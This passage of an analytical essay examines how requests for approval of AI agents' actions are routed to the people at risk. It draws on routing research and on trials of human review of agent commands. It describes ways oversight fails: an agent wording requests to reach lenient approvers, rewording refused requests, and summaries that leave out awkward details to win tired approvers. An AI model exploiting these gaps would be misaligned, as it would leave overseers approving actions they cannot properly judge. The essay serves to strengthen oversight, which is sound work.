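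### How easily the ranking changes

Suppose the agent identifies everyone correctly and is unsure only about the chance of a leak. Finance's expected loss stays at £6,000 whatever that chance is, and the customers' expected loss matches it when the chance is 0.75%. The request therefore goes to the customers' side above 0.75% and to finance below it.

| Chance of a leak | Customers' expected loss | Party at risk | Parties with at least half the largest loss |
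|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | £2,000 | Finance | Finance |
| 0.5% | £4,000 | Finance | Finance and customers |
| 0.75% | £6,000 | Tie | Finance and customers |
| 1% | £8,000 | Customers | Finance and customers |
| 2% | £16,000 | Customers | Customers |

Small changes to the other figures have similar effects. With a 1% chance of a leak, finance becomes the party at risk if a leak costs each customer less than £15, if the mailing goes to fewer than 30,000 people, or if the chance of a wrong discount rises above about 13%. Removing phone numbers and postal addresses, which would cut the customers' expected loss to £2,000, could also make finance the party at risk. So the agent should recalculate the ranking whenever it changes the action.

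The company can't tell from its own experience whether the leak rate is 0.75% or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, it would take roughly 6,300 similar exports before 0.75% fell outside the usual margin of error. At two exports a month, that would take more than 260 years. Records from many companies would help, provided their mailing services and security were similar. Otherwise the agent might be able to justify only an estimate between 0.5% and 2%, and either party could be the right approver within that range.

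### Comparing money with privacy and safety

The £20 cost to each customer is an even weaker figure. Finance's loss is already in pounds, but somebody has to decide how many pounds a customer's loss of privacy is worth. At £10 per customer, the request would go to finance. At £50, the customers' expected loss would be £20,000, more than three times finance's. The company could base the figure on past compensation payments or on what customers would pay to avoid a leak, but these measure different things and could easily send the request to different approvers.

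Beckers and colleagues point out that adding up harms assumes that one unit of harm to one person equals one unit to another. Even if that assumption holds, the total doesn't show who bears the harm. A policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random seems very different from one that harms 1,000 people from the same poor minority. They suggest listing vulnerable groups in advance and adding a penalty when the average harm to one of them is too far above the average for everyone. For the company, one such group could be customers who have asked it to keep their addresses private.

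People don't treat all small probabilities alike either. Beckers and colleagues note that drivers tend to ignore the familiar risk of a fatal accident, while many Americans avoided flying after September 11, 2001, for fear of another attack. To account for this, the paper replaces each probability p with a weight w(p). If w(1%) were zero, the customers would disappear from the ranking, and if it were 3%, their weighted loss would triple to £24,000. Such weights may describe how people react, but using them would send the request to whoever faces the more frightening risk.

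Weights fitted to data may still be a poor way to compare people's losses. SafetyAnalyst's fitted weights were good at sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, which was their purpose, but they treated every severity above Minor as equal. Destroying someone's ability to function therefore counted no more than a harm they could recover from with significant effort.

Physical safety is the hardest case. Suppose a leak would give the customer who is hiding from a violent former partner a 5% chance of being killed, and the company values a death at £2 million. That customer's expected loss from the mailing is 1% × 5% × £2 million, or £1,000. This is 5,000 times the average customer's 20p and ten times marketing's loss, but well below finance's £6,000. Few people would accept that finance therefore has more at stake.

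An agent could rank the parties separately by financial loss, loss of privacy and physical danger, and ask whoever has the most at stake in each ranking. This may be better than converting every loss to money, because nobody has to decide whether a customer's privacy is worth £10 or £50. For the mailing, the agent would send the discount to finance and the export to the customers' proxy, who would need to know that some of the addresses could put people in danger. Someone must still decide which losses are too small to ask about, or every action with a trivial privacy risk would need another approval.

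Asking both parties also makes sense when their losses are of the same kind and the estimates are close. A simple rule could be to ask every party whose expected loss is at least half the largest. Finance and the customers would then both receive a request if the chance of a leak was anywhere from 0.375% to 1.5%, so the agent wouldn't have to tell 0.75% from 1%. Marketing would never receive one as a party at risk. Even when the estimates are close, one approver can't stand in for the other, because finance has little reason to check the export and the customers' proxy has little reason to check the discount. Asking both does mean more requests and more chances for somebody to refuse.

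### Testing an agent's ranking

No published test appears to measure directly how well agents identify the party at risk, though researchers could do so. Muses-Bench, for example, gives the agent its users' identities and levels of authority, so it can't show whether an agent would notice that someone outside the conversation is at risk.

A suitable test would use past actions whose effects are known from incident reports, refunds, complaints and compensation payments. The agent would see only the information available before each action. It would list the affected parties and estimate the probability and size of each one's loss, and researchers would compare the list with what happened. They would need to count how many of the parties who lost something were missing from the list and how often the agent ranked the party with the largest loss first.

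Testing the agent only on incident reports would overstate its accuracy, because an agent that always predicted disaster would usually be right. The test would also need many similar actions that caused no trouble. A single uneventful export is weak evidence, so researchers would have to group the predictions and check, for instance, whether about one in 100 of the actions given a 1% chance of loss ended in one.

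Simulations could provide more cases. Jha and colleagues' test environment lets researchers set the probability of each error, and a simulated company could let them do the same for leaks and wrong discounts. They would then know each party's true expected loss and could check the entire ranking, including close cases such as 0.75% against 1%. This would test whether an agent reasons well about a company whose risks the researchers chose. It couldn't replace the historical cases, which are hard partly because nobody wrote down all the risks in advance.

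The results would be most informative if researchers compared the agent with simpler methods, such as a rule that always names the requester, an ordinary ownership lookup, and a catalogue with the extra field naming the people a leak would hurt. If the agent couldn't beat that catalogue, the company would do better to put its effort into filling in the field.

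## What happens when a request reaches the wrong person

Whichever rule a company uses, some requests will go to someone the rule wouldn't have picked. The consequences depend mainly on what that person does next. If they pass the request on, the company loses time, but if they approve it, a harmful action may go ahead and the approval will look ordinary in the log.

### How requests go astray

The simplest failure is sending the request to someone in the wrong domain. The agent sends the export request to a finance manager because the campaign has a budget code, although the export mainly puts customers at risk. The manager knows about discounts but has no particular reason to check which columns are in the file.

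A request can also go to somewho used to be responsible for the decision but no longer is. For example, a company's records may still list a privacy officer who has changed jobs. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in Meta's software for suggesting code reviewers, the engineers who check a change before it goes live. The software relied on who had last edited the relevant lines, so it sometimes suggested engineers who had moved to other projects.

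Sometimes the agent leaves an affected party off its list, one of the estimation errors discussed earlier. If it overlooks the customers, the request goes to finance. This error is harder to notice than a wrong domain because finance does have £6,000 at stake, so the manager has good reason to think the request is theirs to answer.

Other requests have no owner. For example, nobody owns a request to export marketing's unregistered spreadsheet copy of the contact table if the employee who made the copy used a shared account and has since left. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) studied a company that didn't use the standard owner tags on its cloud resources. They gave a general-purpose agent 100 of these resources and read-only access to the company's systems. For 11 of the resources, the agent found no owner whom the researchers could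 verify. If the routing software defaults to the requester when it finds no owner, the marketing employee who asked for the export ends up in charge of the customers' data. It is safer to block the action until somebody accepts responsibility.

Finally, the agent's description can send the request to a lenient approver. If the software routes by description, an export described as "refresh the campaign audience" might go to a marketing team leader who approves similar requests all day, while a plainer description of the same export would go to the privacy officer.

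### Keeping the agent out of the routing

An out-of-date record is as likely to send a request to a strict approver as to a lenient one. Routing based on the agent's description of its request is more worrying because it gives the agent some influence over whether the request is approved. If the agent is rewarded for finishing tasks, and some wordings happen to reach people who say yes, training could reinforce those wordings even if the agent isn't being deceptive.

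A separate routing component should therefore choose the approver. It would use the proposed tool call, including the table, the destination and the number of rows, to look up who should decide. The agent could still explain its reasons to the approver, but the explanation wouldn't affect who received the request. The component would also record refusals, so that if the agent resubmitted a refused export with a new description, the request would go back to the person who had refused it. An exact fingerprint of the action would change if the agent removed a single row, so the component would have to compare tables and destinations too.

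Gilat and colleagues divide the work similarly in their system for finding owners. Language models search for evidence, and ordinary code decides whether a conclusion has enough support and calculates the confidence in it. By contrast, ZenSearch's procedure first tries a person the agent has named, which is convenient but leaves the choice with the agent.

Separation has limits. The agent still decides how to divide a task and name its files, so a component that relies on file names can be misled by them. If the component uses the same language model as the agent, both may overlook the same people.

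The company should also be careful about letting requesters choose their approvers. Code authors at Meta pick their own reviewers, with suggestions from software. When Rigby and colleagues trained a new model to predict who would review a change, the most important factor was how long the candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes, with an importance of 34%, compared with 5% for having edited the files before. Familiarity may be useful in code review, but a router trained on a company's past approvals could learn a similar pattern and send marketing's requests to whoever usually approves them.

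### Noisy and silent misrouting

When the wrong person approves a request, the mistake goes unnoticed because nobody has an obvious reason to complain until something goes wrong. The mistake is easy to notice if that person passes the request on. If they wrongly refuse it, a useful action may not happen, but the requester will probably complain and so reveal the mistake.

A simple formula gives the added loss per request from silent misrouting:

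Added loss = m × (d₁ − d₂) × L

Here m is the share of requests that reach the wrong person, and L is the expected loss if nobody checks the action. The right approver would prevent a share d₁ of that loss by catching problems, and the wrong approver would prevent a share d₂.

Suppose 20% of requests reach the wrong approver, who catches 15% of problems, while the right approver would catch 60%. Suppose also that the expected loss is £8,000, as in the mailing example. All these figures are invented. The right approver would reduce the expected loss to £3,200, and the wrong one to £6,800. That £3,600 difference affects one request in five, so misrouting adds an average of £720 to the expected loss per request, or about £17,000 a year for a company that makes two such exports a month.

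The formula assumes that every wrong recipient answers the request. If half of them passed it on to the right person, the added loss would fall to £360, plus the cost of the delay. The formula also assumes that dangerous requests are no more likely to be misrouted than safe ones, which is probably optimistic because unusual actions are harder to route and may also be riskier.

Sending a request to the wrong person can even reduce the loss. If a company's rule sends data export requests to the database engineer and one goes to the privacy officer by mistake, the officer may well catch more problems than the engineer would.

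Researchers have measured m, or something like it, for bug reports, cloud incidents and code reviews, but apparently not for agents' approval requests. No published study seems to have measured the difference between d₁ and d₂, so it is unclear whether a wrong approver is nearly as good as the right one or almost useless. L has to be estimated for each action, which is difficult.

### How often organisations send work to the wrong people

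Bug reports provide some of the largest datasets on misrouted requests. In *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs*, Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann (2009) analysed 145,000 reports from Eclipse, a programming tool, and 300,000 from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracing each from the first developer assigned to it to the one who fixed the bug. Among bugs with a verified fix, 44% of Eclipse's and 37% of Mozilla's were reassigned at least once. Across the two projects, sixty of these bugs went through ten or more developers. Each reassignment took an average of 50 days.

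Not every transfer was a mistake. Some developers passed on a bug because the faulty code wasn't theirs, but others wanted to bring in someone with extra expertise. In a 2009 mailing-list thread called *Bug Tossing Graphs*, Eclipse developer Martin Oberhuber noted that some of the developers in the team's charts had retired, and that many of the transfers might have been them giving up all their bugs on a single day.

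Jeong and colleagues used the transfer history to suggest a better recipient. For each developer who had passed bugs on, they calculated how often the bugs ended up with each eventual fixer. If Dan eventually fixed two of the three bugs that Carol passed on and Erin fixed the other, Carol's next bug would have a 67% chance of belonging with Dan. This method reduced transfers by up to 72%. An approval router could learn the same way, but only from requests that somebody had passed on.

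In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) studied nine months of incidents that passed through the team running the physical network for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In 58% of them, either another team had investigated first or the problem turned out to belong to someone else. Misrouted incidents took ten times as long to resolve on average, partly because difficult incidents are harder both to route and to fix. Gao and colleagues estimate that better routing could still save an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day.

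They also examined 200 rerouted incidents in detail. In 122 of them, at least one team had joined the investigation because the affected system depended on its equipment, although the equipment was working. More teams tended to get involved when none of them was responsible. In one incident, a customer couldn't connect to a shared folder because they had misconfigured their own firewall, but the suspected causes included storage, network switches, the load balancer and Microsoft's firewalls.

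Gao and colleagues propose a "Scout" for each team that needs one, a program that uses the team's own monitoring data to predict whether the team is responsible for an incident. The network team's Scout identified about 98% of the team's incidents, and about 98% of the incidents it attributed to the team did belong to it. The Scout did not route incidents during the evaluation, but following its predictions would have shortened 65% of the misrouted ones.

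The idea suits approval requests quite well. Finance could have a program that looks for discounts and payments, and the privacy office could have one that looks for customer data leaving the company. Each program would need to handle only its own domain. If the agent forgot to consider the customers, the privacy office's program could still claim the request.

Code review is a closer comparison because reviewers, like approvers, can accept something they don't understand. *A Large-Scale Study on Source Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2018) cites an analysis by Thongtanunam and colleagues of more than 1,400 reviews from four open-source projects. Between 4% and 30% of the reviews had a problem with who was assigned, and the code changes in those reviews took about 12 days longer to approve.

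Better suggestions don't always change whom people ask. In *Does reviewer recommendation help developers?*, Kovalenko, Tintarev and colleagues examined over 21,000 code reviews at the software company JetBrains, which replaced its recommendation method partway through the period. Neither method matched developers' choices better while it was in use than while it was not, so the researchers found no sign that the recommendations influenced anyone. In a survey of about 500 Microsoft developers, 92% said they usually knew whom to ask before they created the review. Developers at JetBrains also complained that the software was slow to reflect changes in code ownership.

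These developers could ignore a bad suggestion, and so could authors at Meta. When Rigby and colleagues moved less busy reviewers up the list there, authors skipped the unsuitable ones and chose someone lower down. If software routes an agent's request automatically, no knowledgeable author can reject a bad suggestion before the request is sent.

### Routing with language models

Language models have considerably improved routing in some large companies. *Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cloud incidents in which one model rewrites the report in the company's own vocabulary and another proposes candidate teams. Each candidate team has an agent that can search that team's logs. The agents share what they find and vote on which team should take the incident. In its best results, the system was 97% accurate and cut the time before the right team got involved by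 91%.

Voting would be a poor way to choose an approver because agents for marketing and finance could outvote the privacy office's agent, even though only the privacy office noticed the danger to customers. A router should let any domain claim the request by showing that it has something at stake, even if the others disagree.

Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes a simpler arrangement in which a team's agent can reject an incident, then return it, send it elsewhere or leave it for an engineer. By January 2025, six Azure teams were using such agents, with 90% accuracy, and one team resolved its incidents 38% faster. *Intelligent Triage*, a 2026 industry paper, used language models to extract routing rules that come with reasons, and its accuracy was about 10% higher over more than six months of use in Azure. Reasons would also help approvers.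 For example, a finance manager who reads "sent to you because of the discount" can see that the request doesn't account for the customers.

A general model with no local knowledge can do much worse than basic text matching. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), GPT-4.1 sent 26% to 33% of tickets to the right place on one dataset, compared with 50% for a basic text-matching method. On IT tickets, GPT-4.1 got 36% to 41% right and the basic method got 88%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a newer one would still have to find out how a particular company divides up its work.

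The number of possible recipients also matters. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested three frontier models on sending requests to specialised software agents. As the number of options rose from 10 to 110, the models' scores on vague requests fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. Shortlisting similar options before choosing one recovered 10 or 11 points.

In the comparison by Gilat and colleagues, local knowledge helped most when a resource's name and records did not identify an owner. In those cases, their specialised system found 117 of the 123 people who worked directly on the resources, and the general-purpose agent found 47. The specialised system had first learned how the company recorded its work, and it followed links between tickets, code changes and staff directories. When the name or records did identify an owner, the two did about equally well,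 finding 47 and 48 of 49 owners. These results come from one company, and nobody could count the people both systems missed. The researchers work for a security company and were testing their own design. But the result suggests that an agent can do much better than an ownership lookup when records are incomplete.

However, all of these systems look for someone who can fix, review or take responsibility for something. Their success at that doesn't show that they could find the party at risk.

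### What carries over to approvals

An engineer who receives the wrong incident usually can't fix the fault. The alarm and the customer's complaints continue, so the engineer has a good reason to find the right team. But the finance manager who receives the export request can close it by clicking yes.

The transfer rates for bugs and incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often requests are silently misrouted. An approval log with no transfers could mean that every request reached the right person, or that the wrong people approved requests instead of passing them on. The studies do support the conclusion that large organisations often don't know who is responsible for something, and that misrouting can take a long time to correct even when someone notices it.

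Approval requests may be easier to route than incidents in one respect, because each request specifies an exact action, such as which table the agent will export and where the data will go. An incident starts with a symptom, such as a customer who can't reach a database, and the cause could be almost anywhere. A router should therefore find the relevant domain more often for approval requests. This helps less with harms to outsiders, because a company's records mostly show who did the work and seldom who suffered from it.

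Code review studies come closest to the silent case, but they don't measure whether the reviewer knows enough to judge the request either. Rigby and colleagues tracked how long reviewers looked at each change, to check that new recommendations didn't encourage rubber-stamping, and found no significant difference. But someone can spend ten minutes reviewing an export and still not know that the mailing service doesn't need phone numbers.

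### Making mistakes visible, and rarer

The simplest remedy is to add a third button, "not mine to decide", next to "approve" and "deny", so that misrouted requests get noticed. Meta already does something similar by letting reviewers resign from a review they don't feel qualified to do. With the invented figures above, each wrong recipient who uses the button instead of answering saves £3,600 of expected loss, as long as the request then reaches the right person. The button is therefore worthwhile unless the delay costs more than that.

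Pressing the button should return the request to the router with a short reason. If it went back to the agent, the agent could choose the next recipient. The company should also limit how many times a request can change hands. Once a request reaches that limit, a named person has to decide, or the action stays blocked. Without a limit, a risky request could circulate among people who don't want to be responsible for it, much like the bugs that went through ten developers.

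The button works only if people realise they are the wrong person and are willing to say so. A former privacy officer would probably do both. The finance manager, who has a real stake in the campaign, may not realise that anyone else should see the request. A lenient team leader who wants the campaign to succeed has no reason to press the button. It therefore cannot replace a separate routing component.

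Sending the request to a second person helps when the router's first choice may well be wrong. Suppose the first choice is right 80% of the time and one of the top two is right 95% of the time. Asking both would cut the misrouting rate from 20% to 5% and the added loss from £720 to about £180. In a real case at Meta, the new recommender's first suggestion took part in the review 53% of the time, and at least one of its top three did so 73% of the time.

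When a request goes to both the right approver and the wrong one, the result depends heavily on whether both must approve. Suppose the right approver catches 60% of problems, the wrong one catches 15%, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, they stop 66% of the problems, because either one can block the action. If one approval is enough, they stop only the 9% that both catch, which is worse than the 15% the wrong approver would stop alone.

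Two recipients may also each assume that the other is looking. Rigby and colleagues tested this with code changes that authors had assigned to a whole team. For half of the 12,500 authors, the software also picked one reviewer at random from its top three candidates. Those authors' changes spent 11.6% less time in review, though reviewers didn't spend significantly less time examining them. An agent should therefore address its request to named people and ask each a specific question, such as whether the discount is right.

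Of these remedies, only audits can show how common silent misrouting is. Someone who neither built the router nor approved the actions would take a random sample of approved requests and use the exact tool calls to work out who should have received each one. If 20 of 100 sampled requests had gone to the wrong person, the true rate would probably be between 12% and 28%. Auditors could also look separately at approvals that took only a few seconds, and at requests that were refused and then approved under a new description.

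It would be a mistake to score the router by how often it picks the person who approved similar requests in the past. If marketing employees have always approved their own exports, a router that sends every export to marketing will score perfectly. Historical tests can also mispredict live results. At Meta, a test on past reviews suggested that prioritizing less busy reviewers would reduce the accuracy of the top suggestion by 21 percentage points, but the drop in the live trial was about 5 points.

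A company could also measure the missing term in the formula by writing some export requests with deliberate faults, such as unnecessary phone numbers or the wrong mailing service, and sending each at random to either the right approver or a plausible wrong one. None of these exports would run, even if approved. Better routing would be worth little if the right approvers caught 60% of the faults and the wrong ones caught 55%, but the company would have good reason to spend money on it if the wrong ones caught only 15%.

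## Do people review more carefully when the loss would be theirs?

The expected-loss rule works as a safety measure only if the people it picks catch more faults than those the company would otherwise ask. Its supporters naturally expect this, on the assumption that people look harder when they have something to lose. If that assumption is wrong, sending the export request to the customers' side adds delay without improving the review, and the company might as well ask the most skilled reviewer available. Someone who defends the rule only on grounds of consent doesn't need the assumption, since the customers' right to be asked doesn't depend on how well they would check the file.

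An approver can refuse more requests without reviewing them more carefully. Suppose ten out of 100 exports have a fault. An approver who refuses half of all exports at random will stop about five faulty ones and 45 good ones. An approver who opens every file might stop eight faulty ones and two good ones. Having something to lose is a reason for caution, which could produce either pattern. The safety argument requires approvers to review carefully, as the second one does, but much of the research measures only caution.

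In most companies, the approver also doesn't bear the loss personally. The finance manager would be approving a £6,000 risk to the company's money, and the privacy officer's own details probably aren't in the contact table. So even if people review much more carefully when the loss would be theirs, this would apply to only some of the people the rule picks.

### A trial in which nobody had anything to lose

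The most direct figures on how well people review agents' actions come from a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

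| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, but the drop still looks like approval fatigue. Fatigue can't be the main problem, though, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

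The trial has a serious limitation for the routing question because it didn't include a comparison group of testers with a stake in the outcome. The testers weren't working in their own codebases and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped out the project. The trial therefore shows that people with nothing to lose can be very poor reviewers, which supporters of the expected-loss rule would already have predicted. It provides little evidence about how carefully a finance manager would check a discount that finance will have to honour.

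Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Outside companies tested how well the classifier resists attacks, but those tests didn't involve human approvers either.

### What users do with their own work

Claude Code's ordinary users have more to lose than the testers, since the agent runs on their computers and changes projects they care about. They approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

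Users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Evidently, people don't want to inspect every action even when their own work is at stake. But these users also want the task finished, so they are more like the marketing employee than the customers.

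Users in the same population reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Their stake in the project is much the same for a plan as for a command, so something else must explain most of the gap in rejection rates. A plan describes the work in words the user can judge, and it arrives when changing course is still easy. Plans may also need changes more often than individual commands do. Either way, the comparison suggests that a company could gain a lot by changing what it shows approvers, even if it kept the same approvers.

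Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

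These percentages are hard to interpret because they describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have had different skills or given the agent different work. A model also graded the sessions and could have made errors. The result fits the trial, but it doesn't measure how much safer auto mode is or whether users with more to lose approved less harm.

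### When the password is your own

A study of online banking came closer to varying what people had to lose. Schechter, Dhamija, Ozment and Fischer asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary banking tasks and removed signs that the connection was secure. Participants who played a role with made-up credentials behaved significantly less securely than those who used their own accounts.

But having a real account at stake was far from enough to make people careful. Of 25 people who used their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords even after the researchers removed the image meant to show they were on the bank's real site. When a full-page warning finally replaced the login page, over a third of people using their real credentials still logged in, according to Adam Shostack's blog post *Why Johnny Can’t Bank Safely*.

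Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, argues that the method overstates how often people ignore such warnings in real life, because it neglects the psychology of taking part in research. This is a bigger problem for the percentages than for the comparison between the groups, since both groups were taking part in research. Another weakness of the comparison is that giving away a made-up password harms nobody, so a role player who noticed the warning had little reason to stop. The people with real accounts may have been more cautious without looking any more carefully.

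### Choosing for oneself and for other people

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether people take more risks for themselves or for others. They usually report the difference as *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.10 is tiny. If one person chose for themselves and another for a stranger, a guess about which one took more risk would be right about 53% of the time.

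Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, pooled the research and found that people made slightly riskier choices for others, with an overall difference of about that size. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. A meta-analysis of 28 results by Atanasov, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found instead that people were a little more cautious for others (*d* = 0.15), and that the gap was larger when a loss was possible (*d* = 0.33).

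The disagreement is partly due to the kinds of decision involved. Batteux and colleagues found that people took more risks for themselves than for others in medical decisions, and in financial decisions described as losses. In decisions about relationships and social situations, they were more cautious for themselves. Approving the mailing involves possible losses, so the findings on losses suggest that a proxy might be more cautious with the customers' details than the customers would be. For the expected-loss rule to outperform a neutral reviewer, the customers would need to be more cautious than the proxy.

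Most of these experiments used students or other members of the public. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences*, ran four with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Each participant chose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague, in a hypothetical case from working life such as a pension investment or a round of layoffs. Choices made for oneself and for others did not differ consistently. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.25 to 0.4, but could easily have missed one of 0.10.

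Mayiwar also measured care more directly, by timing the decisions and asking participants how thoroughly they had analysed the options. Neither measure was reliably higher when people chose for themselves. In the main analysis, financial advisers reported relying more on intuition when the pension was their own, which doesn't suggest a more careful review.

Other studies of how carefully people decide have had mixed results. Mayiwar cites an experiment in which people looked at more information when choosing for others, in scenarios such as job offers, and a lottery experiment in which they processed more information when choosing for themselves. Rigoli, Preller and Dolan (2018) found that people's gambles followed the value of the options more closely when their own money was involved, but only among participants who said they wanted to distribute rewards unequally. People who cared about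 treating the other person fairly seem to have been just as attentive when gambling for that person.

All of these experiments give participants the information they need to choose, but an approver may never open the file or notice the phone numbers in it. Most also compare people choosing for themselves with people who have no reason to favour either option, whereas the marketing employee gains from approving the request. In the experiments by Andersson and Holm, people took more risks with others' money when they had incentives to do so. The research therefore supports taking the decision away from whoever profits from approval better than it supports giving it to whoever would bear the loss.

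### Having to answer for the decision

An approver also has a personal stake if they will have to explain a bad decision. Researchers have tested whether this kind of accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information.

The bias can be strong. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the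 aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 against 83.7, because it was usually right. An approver who relies on an agent's summary could similarly do well on most requests but miss the few that matter.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. But conscientious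 people may both feel more accountable and check more, so a company can't assume that assigning responsibility would have the same effect.

Accountability may make people careful even when the loss wouldn't be theirs. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, but not when they were accountable for their choices. This is a reason to ask the person with authority, who has to answer for the decision, rather than the customers, who don't.

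### Experts reviewing other people's risks

Hospitals offer a long record of people responding to automated warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, the software displays an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. The patient bears most of the risk, although the doctor could face a complaint or a lawsuit.

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

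Experts judged many of the overrides appropriate, with the share ranging from 29.4% to 100% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes medical practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there still accepted only 40% of the alerts they saw. Even in a sample from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, reviewers found 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other overrides in that sample put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage and dangerously low blood pressure. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, as is a 97% approval rate.

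*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians ignore alerts, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians who received over 1.2 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients and visits made no difference, so the problem seemed to be too many uninformative messages rather than too much work.

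Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although each group accepted fewer than 1%. Neither group would have taken the drugs, so this gap probably has more to do with training, habits or professional role than with who would be harmed. None of these studies shows what would happen if the decision went to someone with more to lose. Patients have far more at stake than their doctors, but most couldn't judge a drug interaction.

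Change advisory boards, committees that must approve changes to live systems, are a comparable arrangement in software companies. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by people outside the team slows delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with a smaller share of changes causing failures. The book *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, reached the same conclusion from surveys between 2014 and 2017. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, using a separate survey, found no link between sending every change to a board and having fewer failures.

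Britain's financial regulator studied about a million changes at financial firms and found that review boards approved over 90% of the major ones they considered, according to sysdesign-wiki. At some firms, the board didn't reject a single change in 2019.

These are correlations, and companies with frequent failures may well create a board in response. The surveys also don't separate the effect of having something to lose from the effect of understanding the change. DORA recommends review by colleagues on the same team, who understand the change better than a board does and may also have to repair the damage at night. DORA's explanation is that people far removed from a change may not see its implications. That is a problem for the expected-loss rule, because the party at risk is often far removed from the change too.

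### How reviewing wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Their position paper connects decades of research on automation with early studies of people using AI, but reports no new trial. People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, lose track of what is happening and start to rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. When the agent makes a serious mistake, the approver may no longer have the skill to recognise it, even if the loss would be theirs.

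Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, tired approvers will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Agents would then produce more of these summaries, making the next review harder. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to train an agent on approvals that nobody has audited.

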